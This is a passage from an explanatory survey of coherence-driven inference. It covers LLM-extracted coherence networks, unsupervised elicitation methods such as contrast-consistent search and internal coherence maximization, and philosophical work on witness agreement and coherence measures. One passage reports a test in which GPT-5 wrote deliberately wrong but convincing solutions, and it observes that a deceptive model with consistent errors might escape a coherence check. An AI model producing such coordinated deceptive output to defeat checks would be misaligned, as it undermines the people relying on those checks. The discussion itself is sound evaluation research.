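*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) reports that researchers have almost always built coherence networks by hand. To test whether language models could build them instead, Huntsman and Thomas generated sets of claims from known networks and asked models to reconstruct the links from the text. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning did well from a single prompt. The correct links were implicit in the wording of the claims, so the experiment tested how well the models could read.

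In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) applied the method to real disputes. A language model extracts the main claims from a text, and a model then rates the links between them several times so that the program can use the mean or median rating. An ordinary optimisation program then finds the best split. Huntsman scores a split by adding up the weights of the links between the two groups and reversing the sign. This score equals Thagard's minus the total weight of the positive links, which is the same for every split, so both scores favour the same splits. Finding the best split is a form of the maximum cut problem. No known method solves it quickly for every large network, but a program can check every split of a small one, such as the 524,288 splits of twenty claims.

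One of Huntsman's examples is the meeting of Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. Six of the extracted claims concerned how to end the war in Ukraine. The best split of these claims scored 1.5 and the worst −5. One side of the best split contained the claims that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and repeatedly broken agreements, that earlier diplomacy had failed because of Russian violations, and that a ceasefire without guarantees was therefore meaningless. The other side contained the claims that a ceasefire should come first, that diplomacy was the best way to peace, and that open hostility to Vladimir Putin would hinder it.

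Huntsman, not the calculation, determined which side to accept. He treated the claim about occupation and broken agreements as an established fact, and accepting it brought in the other two claims on its side. But the split also requires the program to reject the claim that diplomacy is the best way to peace, and the accepted fact hardly shows that claim to be false. The network has a positive link between the diplomacy claim and the one about guarantees. A person could believe both, but a program that has to put every claim on one side or the other may separate them to satisfy stronger links elsewhere.

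In two other examples, Huntsman had no established facts to start from. For the Melian Dialogue, Thucydides' account of Athens demanding the surrender of Melos, the best split mostly reproduced the two sides of the argument. For the courtroom play *Inherit the Wind*, it separated the opposing lawyers' arguments. Huntsman says that in such cases a person has to review the result and choose a side. The method is useful for finding the camps in a debate, but these examples do not test whether the claims it accepts are true more often than those it rejects.

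Huntsman also compared GPT-4's ratings with an expert's for a model of the 1988 *USS Vincennes* incident, in which the ship's captain had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. Huntsman concluded that GPT-4 outperformed the expert, because its rating was better in each of their four largest disagreements. The evidence for this is thin, because in two of the four cases the expert had recognised that the claims were consistent but marked them as inconsistent for technical reasons.

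Consistency ratings alone can also miss important links. In the office example, the power could fail and the software could crash on the same day, so a model might rate H1 and H2 as perfectly consistent. Their link is negative because they are rival explanations. Without that link, accepting both hypotheses ties with accepting only the software crash, at two satisfied links each. A gate built this way needs to check for rival explanations as well as contradictions.

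### Choosing a model's answers by consistency

Language models can also supply the beliefs themselves. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked a model yes-no questions about animals and plants and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. A separate program then reversed answers where doing so gave the best overall fit with supplied rules, such as that birds have wings, and with the model's more confident answers. The system also showed the model relevant stored beliefs before asking it further questions. The system's answers became more consistent and more accurate.

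The model's confidence served as data priority here, and the rules came from outside the model. If the model's answers imply that a swallow is a bird and that it has no wings, the rule that birds have wings shows that one of the answers is probably wrong, and the model's confidence in each suggests which. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on the rules being mostly true and the model being more confident when it was right. With bad rules, the same procedure would have made the answers consistent with each other but wrong.

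Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without supplied rules about the subject matter. They looked for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to convert the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "no" statement, the training minimises the average over all questions of

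$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. After a prompt full of wrong answers, one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. So the activations contained information that the model did not always use in its answers.

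The swap symmetry also appears here, because exchanging $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question reverses every answer without changing the formula's value. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also sketched a way to choose between the two without knowing the correct answers.

The formula allows far more than one reversal, because it connects the two statements within each question but has no term that connects different questions. In Thagard's terms, the network has a separate part for each question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question can satisfy the formula perfectly. If $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms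 equal 0. For example, a probe that answered yes to every question containing an even number of letters would satisfy the conditions perfectly.

The proof shows that such probes exist, and leaves open whether training would find them. In their experiments, it often did. The researchers took film reviews, which a probe can normally sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her stated opinion instead of the tone of the review. (They may have detected only whether her word matched the answer in the statement, as Farquhar and colleagues note.)

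The consistency condition may also have contributed little to the original success. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% from a method that doesn't use consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most. Truth was often a prominent difference between the two statements, so both methods found it, but they found other differences when those were more prominent.

### Internal coherence maximization

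Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, connected the questions to one another. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with a set of claims and a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text and not yet tuned as an assistant. It looks for the set of true and false labels with the highest value of

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})-I$$

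where $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, $I$ is the number of logical inconsistencies, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures mutual predictability. It is high when the model, having read all the other claims with their labels, would expect the label that each claim has. The inconsistency term covers simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right.

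Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates an inconsistency, try the consistent alternatives for the claims involved and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.
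5. Repeat.

The occasional acceptance of a worse score lets the search escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train or prompt the model and tested it on new examples. In the table, "correct labels" are the benchmark's own labels.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Other labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
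| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Recognising correct solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

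Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using preference labels the method had produced. On average, it performed as well as a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

The blog task also shows that labels can be consistent without being accurate. People labelled the training examples with no inconsistencies but were right 53.8% of the time.

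Mutual predictability depends heavily on what the model has already learned. The paper gives a small example with four claims. Two compare lying with honesty, and two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The claims in each pair are opposites, such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty", and the consistency rule requires exactly one of them to be true. This leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability is higher for the two that treat both comparisons the same way, rating either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating as more harmless. The first of these scores higher because the model has learned what "harmless" means. That learning plays the same role as observations in Thagard's model.

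The method fails when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Labels favouring the sun poems would have been consistent and followed one simple rule, but the model's knowledge of good poetry gave no basis for that rule, and the results were no better than guessing.

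The starting labels also matter, because a belief store often already contains errors. When the search started with only a few labels, all of them wrong, it still did fairly well because it could revise them later. But in preliminary tests, it often got stuck in a poor solution when every claim started with a label, whether random or taken from the model's direct answers. This suggests that a search for coherence may repair a few early mistakes but help much less when a store already contains many.

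### How much of the gain comes from coherence

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as searching for coherence, so the impressive scores do not show that the search produced them. The paper measured how much each method closed the gap in performance between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Showing it a few examples with *random* labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so the improvement must have come from seeing the kind of question and the form of the reply.

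A second method fed the model's answers from one round back to it as examples for the next, and corrected logical inconsistencies between rounds. It closed 83 to 100% of the gap. Coherence may still account for some of this, because a model's answers tend to be predictable from the earlier answers it has just read. But the method never computes or maximises mutual predictability, so the compute-heavy search seems to add little on these tasks.

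The 90.9% score on TruthfulQA is not a clean measure of what coherence can do without outside information because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that task used the correct answers. It required any two replies to the same question to have the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that is not a national capital, and four of the replies name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires the system to label these four replies all true or all false. If the model correctly labels one of them false, it gets the other three right as well.

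They also had trouble reproducing the method. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. A user without the correct answers would not know when to stop.

Two studies came closer to isolating the effect of coherence by comparing sets of labels with equal accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that their own labels worked better as examples than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used a similar control in getting a model to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as people in one country or supporters of one party. On two sets of survey questions, the coherent labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight percentage points. On one of the two sets, the less coherent labels were no better than giving the model no examples.

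This is good evidence that coherence affects how well a set of examples conveys an idea to the model. Both sets of labels in the comparison were equally accurate by design, so it cannot show that coherent labels are more often correct. The coherence score also comes from a language model, and a set scores well when such a model can easily predict it. Wen and colleagues suspect that their labels worked better because the labels matched the model's own understanding of the task. The results of Mahbub and colleagues fit this explanation. Coherent examples helped a good deal in predicting opinions in Turkey and Jordan, but made no significant difference for Nigeria or Russia and made predictions for Brazil worse. These tests also counted whatever most of the group said as the correct answer, whether or not the opinion was true.

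### When truth is not the easiest pattern to find

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods on data containing a pattern that competes with truth. They used contrast-consistent search and a method that feeds answers from one round into the next, among others. They did not run internal coherence maximization, but the feedback method had produced labels similar in accuracy to its labels with much less computation.

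In one test, the model had to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems, and each prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense did much less harm, presumably because the model gives more weight to an opinion than to these details.

Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Nearly every method's answers about which statements were true matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Coherence could permit this because if a program labels every statement from one side "true" and every statement from the other "false", each label is highly predictable from the rest, even though the labels follow political side rather than truth.

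The model's confidence is not a reliable warning either. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements about what governments ought to do, which have no agreed right answer, and the methods' confidence was about the same on both. Failures like these can go unnoticed if nobody has the correct answers to compare with.

### What a coherent whole guarantees

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence $\chi$ of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model assigns to the whole set. Internal coherence maximization uses a closely related quantity. They argue that the model already gained the information that improves its answers during pretraining, and that the search for coherence brings it out.

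Their example about sauces also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that the most coherent set may not contain the most truths. A person has a 30% chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise the person has mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5% chance. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. But mustard is correct for the burger 35% of the time, and ketchup is correct for the fries 35% of the time, so guessing mustard and ketchup gives 0.7 correct answers on average, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise twice. Choosing the most coherent set means choosing the combination most likely to be right as a whole. A designer who wants as many stored claims as possible to be true might do better to judge each claim by its own probability, given all the evidence.

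One of their theorems concerns what coherence can add when some correct answers are available. Suppose a set of answers covers many questions and someone checks $N$ of them, chosen at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 checked answers and $\delta$ at 5%, the limit is about 23 percentage points if $\chi$ is −50 and about 32 if $\chi$ is −100, so the more coherent set gets the tighter guarantee. But the guarantee covers only how well the checked answers represent the rest. If the checked answers are mostly wrong, a coherent set is probably mostly wrong elsewhere too, and if nobody has checked any answers, the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues also offer a conjecture about why maximising coherence can work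 without a separate check against known answers.

They tried a version of the method on a small model solving school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, though picking that round requires knowing the correct answers. In early trials, the search sometimes settled on highly coherent but mostly wrong answers, so they kept mixing in answers the model gave without the accumulated examples.

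Their most direct test of coherence as a sign of truth separated it from the plausibility of each answer. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model then scored them. Judged one at a time, the deceptive solutions seemed *more* probable to it than the honest ones. The researchers next calculated how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately:

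$$\log P(\text{all the solutions})-\sum_i \log P(\text{solution } i)$$

This measure was higher for the honest solutions, so coherence carried information about truth that the judge's opinion of each solution did not. The test was preliminary, and its design probably favoured coherence. Correct solutions to related problems draw on the same mathematics, while GPT-5 had been told to make each solution wrong and convincing, but not to make the errors fit together. A deceptive model that repeated one false principle across all five problems might have scored much better.

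## What agreement among independent witnesses can show

Liars who have not conferred are unlikely to tell matching stories, just as GPT-5's deceptive solutions did not fit together well. C. I. Lewis based an argument on this in 1946. His argument supports a more modest view of coherence than BonJour's, in which agreement can strengthen evidence only if that evidence already has some credibility of its own.

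### Lewis's witnesses and BonJour's reply

Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to begin with. But a false witness could have told any of many stories, so several are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. Lewis compared this to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a large collection. The agreement therefore makes the story highly probable.

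Lewis attached two conditions. First, the witnesses must not have conferred. Otherwise, unreliable reporters would serve the truth whenever they "fudged their stories into agreement" (Lewis, quoted in Olsson 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*). Second, each report must have some credibility of its own, however slight. Lewis was mainly interested in memory, and held that if seeming to remember something gave no reason at all to believe it, no amount of agreement among memories would provide one.

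BonJour accepted the first condition and rejected the second. He argued in 1985 that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement among them will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if every witness is a known habitual liar. His theory depended on this claim because it gave observational beliefs no initial credibility.

### Counting reports about the bridge

Suppose again that the north bridge is closed one day in ten, but that the drivers are less reliable than before. Each reports a closure on 60% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 20% of the days when it is open, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 3. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9 after one report, 9 to 9 after two and 27 to 9 after three.

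| Reports that the bridge is closed | Independent drivers | Later drivers copy the first | Drivers who report closures equally often on open and closed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Two | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Three | 75% | 25% | 10% |

The first column of results shows Lewis's case, in which one driver's report doesn't make the closure likely but three independent reports together do. In the second column, a copied report was certain once the first driver had spoken, whether or not the bridge was closed, so its likelihood ratio is 1. In the last column, each driver is as likely to report a closure when the bridge is open as when it is closed.

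Lewis thought that the exact credibility of a single report hardly matters, because lower credibility only means that more reports need to agree. This is true up to a point. Raising the probability to 90% takes four independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, eleven with a ratio of 1.5, or 47 with a ratio of 1.1. A delivery agent will seldom hear from 47 drivers who haven't influenced one another.

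### Why worthless reports stay worthless together

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that the result in the last column must hold, and Olsson later generalised the proof. Let $A$ be the claim that the bridge is closed, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports of it. Lewis and BonJour disagree about whether three conditions can hold at once.

*Conditional independence.* Once it is settled whether the bridge is closed, one report tells us nothing about whether the other will arrive:

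$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)=P(E_2\mid A),\qquad P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)=P(E_2\mid \neg A)$$

*No individual credibility.* Neither report alone changes the probability of a closure:

$$P(A\mid E_1)=P(A),\qquad P(A\mid E_2)=P(A)$$

*Justification by agreement.* The two reports together raise it:

$$P(A\mid E_1,E_2)>P(A)$$

The proof takes two steps. By Bayes's theorem, a report that leaves the probability of $A$ where it was must have a likelihood ratio of 1. And if the reports are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the separate ratios:

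$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid A)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \neg A)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid \neg A)}=1\times 1=1$$

The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, and the third condition is false. A thousand such reports would also leave the odds unchanged, since the product would still be 1. If each ratio is above 1, the product is larger than either of them, so agreement between conditionally independent and slightly credible reports always raises the odds more than either report would alone. Lewis was right on both counts if these conditions match what he and BonJour meant.

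Two witnesses can be conditionally independent even when one's report makes the other's more probable, as it nearly always does if both are informative. Before either driver has spoken, the chance that the second will report a closure is 24%. After the first driver reports one, it rises to 30%, because the bridge is now more likely to be closed. Olsson points out that this link between the reports is harmless, since it arises from the state of the bridge. Conditional independence excludes only links that arise in other ways, such as through a phone call between the drivers.

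### What it means to lack credibility

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche (2010) gives a case that shows why BonJour's intuition is hard to give up. A crime has ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, independently name Smith. It seems clear that Smith did it.

Smith is therefore very probably guilty, but these witnesses have credibility in the sense of the theorem. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who always names the culprit, or a liar, who names an innocent suspect at random. A witness names Smith half the time if he is guilty and one time in eighteen if he is innocent. One report naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%.

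A report changes nothing only if liars are nine times as common as truth-tellers. Three such liars are unlikely to agree by chance. But three such witnesses are also very unlikely to all be truthful, as Tomoji Shogenji points out in a passage Roche quotes in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. The two improbabilities cancel exactly. Three liars are 729 times as probable as three truth-tellers, and if Smith is innocent, three liars will all name him one time in 729. The probability that he is guilty therefore stays at 10%.

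Roche proposes that BonJour meant something else by a lack of credibility. A witness lacks credibility in this sense if a claim is no more likely to be true than false once the witness has made it, so its probability is 50% whatever the prior was. This would explain the remark about habitual liars, whose reports fall below 50%. On this reading BonJour was largely right. After a single driver's report the closure is still probably false, at 25%, but three reports raise its probability to 75%.

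How much agreement can do for such witnesses depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, discusses a formula of Huemer's for two independent witnesses who each choose the right one of $n$ equally likely answers with probability $p$. If they give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

$$\frac{(n-1)p^2}{(n-1)p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

With ten possible answers and witnesses who are right 30% of the time, this probability is 62%. With only two possible answers, it falls to about 16%, because two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must agree. With ten answers and witnesses who are right 10% of the time, the same rate as guessing, it stays at 10%. If they are right only 5% of the time, their agreement on an answer lowers its probability to about 2%. So BonJour's habitual liars can support a story by agreeing on it, provided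 they are right more often than random guessing would be.

That proviso is Lewis's condition. Roche's reading makes BonJour's claim about witnesses true by letting each report count as evidence, but Olsson objects that BonJour's theory was supposed to work without treating reports this way. Roche replies that a coherentist can allow it, because a belief may be correlated with the facts without being justified. In one of BonJour's own examples, Norman, a reliable clairvoyant, believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to trust the belief. Norman's having the belief makes it more probable that the President is there, but BonJour considers the belief unjustified.

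McGrew (2015), in *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, draws the same distinction and concludes that the theorem does not help settle the dispute between coherentists and foundationalists. This seems correct, but it isn't a problem for a designer, because a gate has to estimate how probable a candidate claim is, and the theorem concerns that probability.

McGrew also points out that the calculations assume that the reports were actually made. Van Cleve asks us to imagine that the whole trial, including the witnesses, happens in a dream. The agreement of the testimony would then count for little. Similarly, a language model summarising a conversation might write that two drivers reported a closure when neither did, so that their agreement exists only in the summary.

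### Weaker kinds of independence

Another way to resist the proof is to deny that independent witnesses must be conditionally independent. Lewis's own definition is weaker. It requires only that, if the claim is false, one report does not make another more probable, and it places no restriction on how the reports are related if the claim is true. Olsson considers this too weak, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that the proof does not rule out BonJour's conclusion under Lewis's own definition.

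For example, suppose two drivers use a coin toss to decide whether to report that a bridge is closed. When the bridge is open, they are far apart and each tosses separately. When it is closed, they wait in the same queue, and the second driver repeats whatever the first one says.

| What the agent hears | Chance if the bridge is closed | Chance if it is open | Probability of closure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
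| Both drivers report a closure | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| Exactly one does | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Neither does | 50% | 25% | 18% |

Each driver reports a closure half the time whether or not the bridge is closed, so neither has any individual credibility. They are independent by Lewis's definition because they flip separate coins to decide what to report when the bridge is open. When both report a closure, the probability of one rises from 10% to 18%. The state of the bridge affects only whether the drivers talk to each other, so their agreement is evidence of a closure only because it suggests that they talked. The probability rises just as much when neither driver reports a closure.

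Huemer took this route in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), giving up his earlier refutation. He had required conditional independence to rule out copying, but now thought a weaker condition was enough. Given the first report, the second must be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The two drivers in the queue meet this condition. But Huemer also proved a result that no coherentist wants. If reports with no individual credibility support a claim by agreeing, then the absence of both reports supports it too, as in the case of the silent drivers.

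Huemer therefore revised the other condition as well. A report lacks credibility, on the new definition, if it leaves the probability unchanged when the second witness does *not* make the same report:

$$P(A\mid E_1,\neg E_2)=P(A\mid E_2,\neg E_1)=P(A)$$

The revised conditions can all hold without the unwanted result about silence, but they can also hold for ordinary witnesses. For example, two conditionally independent drivers might each report a closure on 60% of closed days and 40% of open ones. If one reports a closure and the other is silent, the silence exactly cancels the report and the probability of a closure stays at 10%. Two reports raise it to 20%. These drivers therefore lack credibility under the new definition. But if the agent hears from one of them and knows nothing about the other, the probability rises to 14%.

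The same thing happens in every case that meets the revised conditions. After one report, the probability of the claim is an average of its probability if the second witness agrees and its probability if the second witness does not. If the first of these is above the prior and the second equals it, the average must be above the prior. So under Huemer's final position, each witness has the slight credibility that Lewis required. The position shows that "credibility" has more than one reasonable meaning, but it does not refute Lewis's claim.

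### Whether the fault lies with probability

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that the result comes from the probabilistic framework and does not hold in Thagard's. Poston builds a network of claims for a single report, with one hypothesis that the witness is truthful and another that the witness is misleading. Each hypothesis explains the report, and the two tie.

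With two matching reports, the evidence in the network also includes the match itself and the fact that nobody saw the witnesses in contact. The new hypotheses are that the witnesses are independent or that they are colluding. Truthful, independent witnesses would explain the match, and so would misleading, colluding ones, but independence also explains why nobody saw any contact. If we count as Poston does and accept one hypothesis from each contradictory pair, truthful and independent witnesses score 12 and misleading and colluding ones score 11. As BonJour said, a single report gives no support for its own truth, but two matching reports do.

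This result depends on leaving one explanation out of the network, that the witnesses are misleading and independent but match anyway. For a yes-or-no question this is a good explanation, because there is only one wrong answer. If its links are added, that combination also scores 12 and the tie returns. If there are many wrong answers, it is reasonable to leave the explanation out, but then a witness who is as likely to be truthful as misleading has credibility in Lewis's sense, as Roche's witnesses did. The choice of which links to draw therefore depends on an assumption about likelihoods.

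Poston accepts the theorem's result for two witnesses who decide what to say by tossing coins. But he objects that the theorem holds the witnesses' credibility fixed, when in other cases a surprising agreement should improve our opinion of them. The objection has some merit. In the example of the ten suspects, suppose there is a 10% chance that every witness is a truth-teller and a 90% chance that every one is a liar. One report against Smith leaves the probability of his guilt at 10%. Two matching reports raise it to 50%, and three to 90%.

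These figures follow from ordinary probability theory, so the framework is not at fault. The reports are no longer conditionally independent, because each one bears on the honesty of all the witnesses. This case is the most favorable to BonJour, but it requires a prior reason to think that the witnesses' honesty is linked. If each witness is honest or dishonest independently of the others, the improbabilities cancel as before.

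In *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021), Poston offers a true story in support. One night he saw an odd shadow in his small son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his sister said "Oh, it's a snake", though both children often pretended to be among animals. Poston says that none of these events would have moved him on its own, but together they led him to search the room, where he found a snake. The story fits Lewis's view at least as well. Suppose the chance of a snake in the house was 1 in 10,000, and each event was five times as likely if there was a snake as if there wasn't. The first event would raise the chance to about 1 in 2,000, a change too small to notice, but all three would raise it to about 1 in 80, which might well justify a search.

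### Agreement on details

The most useful exception to the impossibility results comes from *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014), which shows that they do not apply when witnesses' testimonies agree on incidental details.

Suppose two drivers who don't communicate each report a bridge closure on half of all days, whether the bridge is open or closed, and always give one of ten equally likely causes. Each gives the real cause if the bridge is closed and makes one up at random if it is open. One driver's report that an overturned lorry has closed the bridge is therefore no evidence of a closure, since it is equally likely whether the bridge is open or closed. But if both drivers mention the lorry, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability of a closure rises from 10% to 53%.

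Lewis's principle still holds if we apply it to everything the drivers said. One message raises the probability that the bridge is closed *and* a lorry has overturned from 1% to 10%. It doesn't make a closure more probable overall, because it makes closures from other causes less probable. An agent that stores only "the north bridge is closed" from each message discards the evidence it needs to judge whether to believe the messages.

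### When a stored belief supports a candidate claim

Claims in a belief store, like the beliefs that interest philosophers, seldom repeat one another. Van Cleve's example is a person who seems to remember smelling a skunk in the night and now sees an overturned dustbin. Olsson's version of the theorem covers such cases. If two reports have different contents, each depends directly only on its own subject, and neither has any credibility, then the reports don't change the probability that both contents are true, however well those contents fit together.

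The delivery agent used the claim that the river is in flood to support the claim that the bridge was closed. In this example, the river floods one day in ten, and the bridge closure rates are the same as before, 10% overall and 40% on flood days. One of the less reliable drivers reports a closure. How much the stored flood claim should add to the agent's confidence that the bridge is closed depends on where the flood claim came from.

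| Origin of the stored claim "the river is in flood" | Probability that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|
| A river gauge that signals a flood on 99% of flood days and 1% of other days | 64% |
| A second driver, who reports floods on 60% of flood days and 20% of other days | 35% |
| A language model's guess, unrelated to the river | 25% |
| The agent's own inference from the driver's report of a closure | 25% |

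The driver's report alone would have given 25%. The guess adds nothing because it carries no information about the river, and the inference adds nothing because all its information was already in the report. A gate that treats everything in the store as settled fact would calculate 67% in all four cases.

A stored belief therefore supports a candidate claim only if the two reached the system by separate routes and each route carries some information. The wording of the claims doesn't show whether either condition holds. Source lineage can show that the agent derived the flood claim from the driver's message. To find out whether a route carries information, someone has to compare past reports with what turned out to be true, both on days when the bridge was open and on days when it was closed.

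Reports can also be partly independent. If the second driver copies the first half the time and otherwise reports independently, two reports bring the probability of a closure to 31%, compared with 25% for pure copying and 50% for full independence. Drivers who have never been in contact can also lose their independence, for instance by listening to the same traffic bulletin on the radio. A lineage record that starts with the drivers' messages would show two separate routes, even though both reports came from that bulletin.

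## Proofs that no coherence measure tracks truth in general

Two theorems from the early 2000s show that no measure of coherence always ranks sets of claims by how much trust they deserve, even when the sources are as independent and credible as Lewis required. Such a measure would be useful because an agent often knows only roughly how reliable its sources are, but can still examine how well their reports fit together.

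### Measuring coherence

A coherence measure takes the probabilities of a set of claims and their combinations and returns a number. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if they had nothing to do with one another:

$$C_{S}=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n)}$$

A value of 1 means that the claims are unrelated, and a higher value that they tend to be true together. Erik Olsson and David Glass independently proposed a measure of overlap in 2002. It divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

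$$C_{OG}=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1\vee\dots\vee A_n)}$$

This runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the claims are true in exactly the same circumstances.

For example, the claims that the river is in flood and that the north bridge is closed might each be true on 10% of days. If the bridge is closed on 40% of flood days, both claims are true on 4% of days and at least one is true on 16%. Shogenji's measure gives 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 4, because the claims are true together four times as often as they would be if they were independent. The Olsson–Glass measure gives 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25, because both claims are true on only a quarter of the days when at least one is.

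The measures can also disagree about which of two pairs is more coherent. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine reports that Mr A and Ms B both went to a party. In one version, he goes with a probability of 90%, and she goes with a probability of 60% if he does and 90% if he doesn't, because she avoids him. In the other, he goes with a probability of 10%, and she goes with a probability of 50% if he does and 10% if he doesn't, because she likes his company. The Olsson–Glass measure prefers the first version, by 0.55 to 0.26. Shogenji's prefers the second, by 3.57 to 0.95. Hartmann and Trpin side with Shogenji here, since in the first version each report counts against the other. Their own measure divides the actual overlap by the overlap that equally probable but unrelated claims would have:

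$$C_{HT}=\frac{P(A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n)}{P(A_1\vee\dots\vee A_n)}\bigg/\frac{P(A_1)\times\dots\times P(A_n)}{1-P(\neg A_1)\times\dots\times P(\neg A_n)}$$

For the flood and the closed bridge this is 0.25 / (0.01 / 0.19) = 4.75.

Branden Fitelson's 2003 measure averages how strongly the claims in a set, singly and in groups, support one another. It is 0 for unrelated claims and reaches its maximum when all the claims are logically equivalent. The number of comparisons needed for such an average grows quickly with the number of claims. For a related measure, Hartmann and Trpin count 28,501 comparisons for ten claims and more than 1.7 billion for twenty, which makes these averages infeasible to compute for a belief store of ordinary size.

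Philosophers have not agreed on a measure of coherence, but the theorems require only that a set's coherence be determined by the probabilities of its claims and of their combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Michael Huemer, calls this assumption the Content Determination Thesis. It implies that the same claims are equally coherent whether they come from reliable or unreliable sources.

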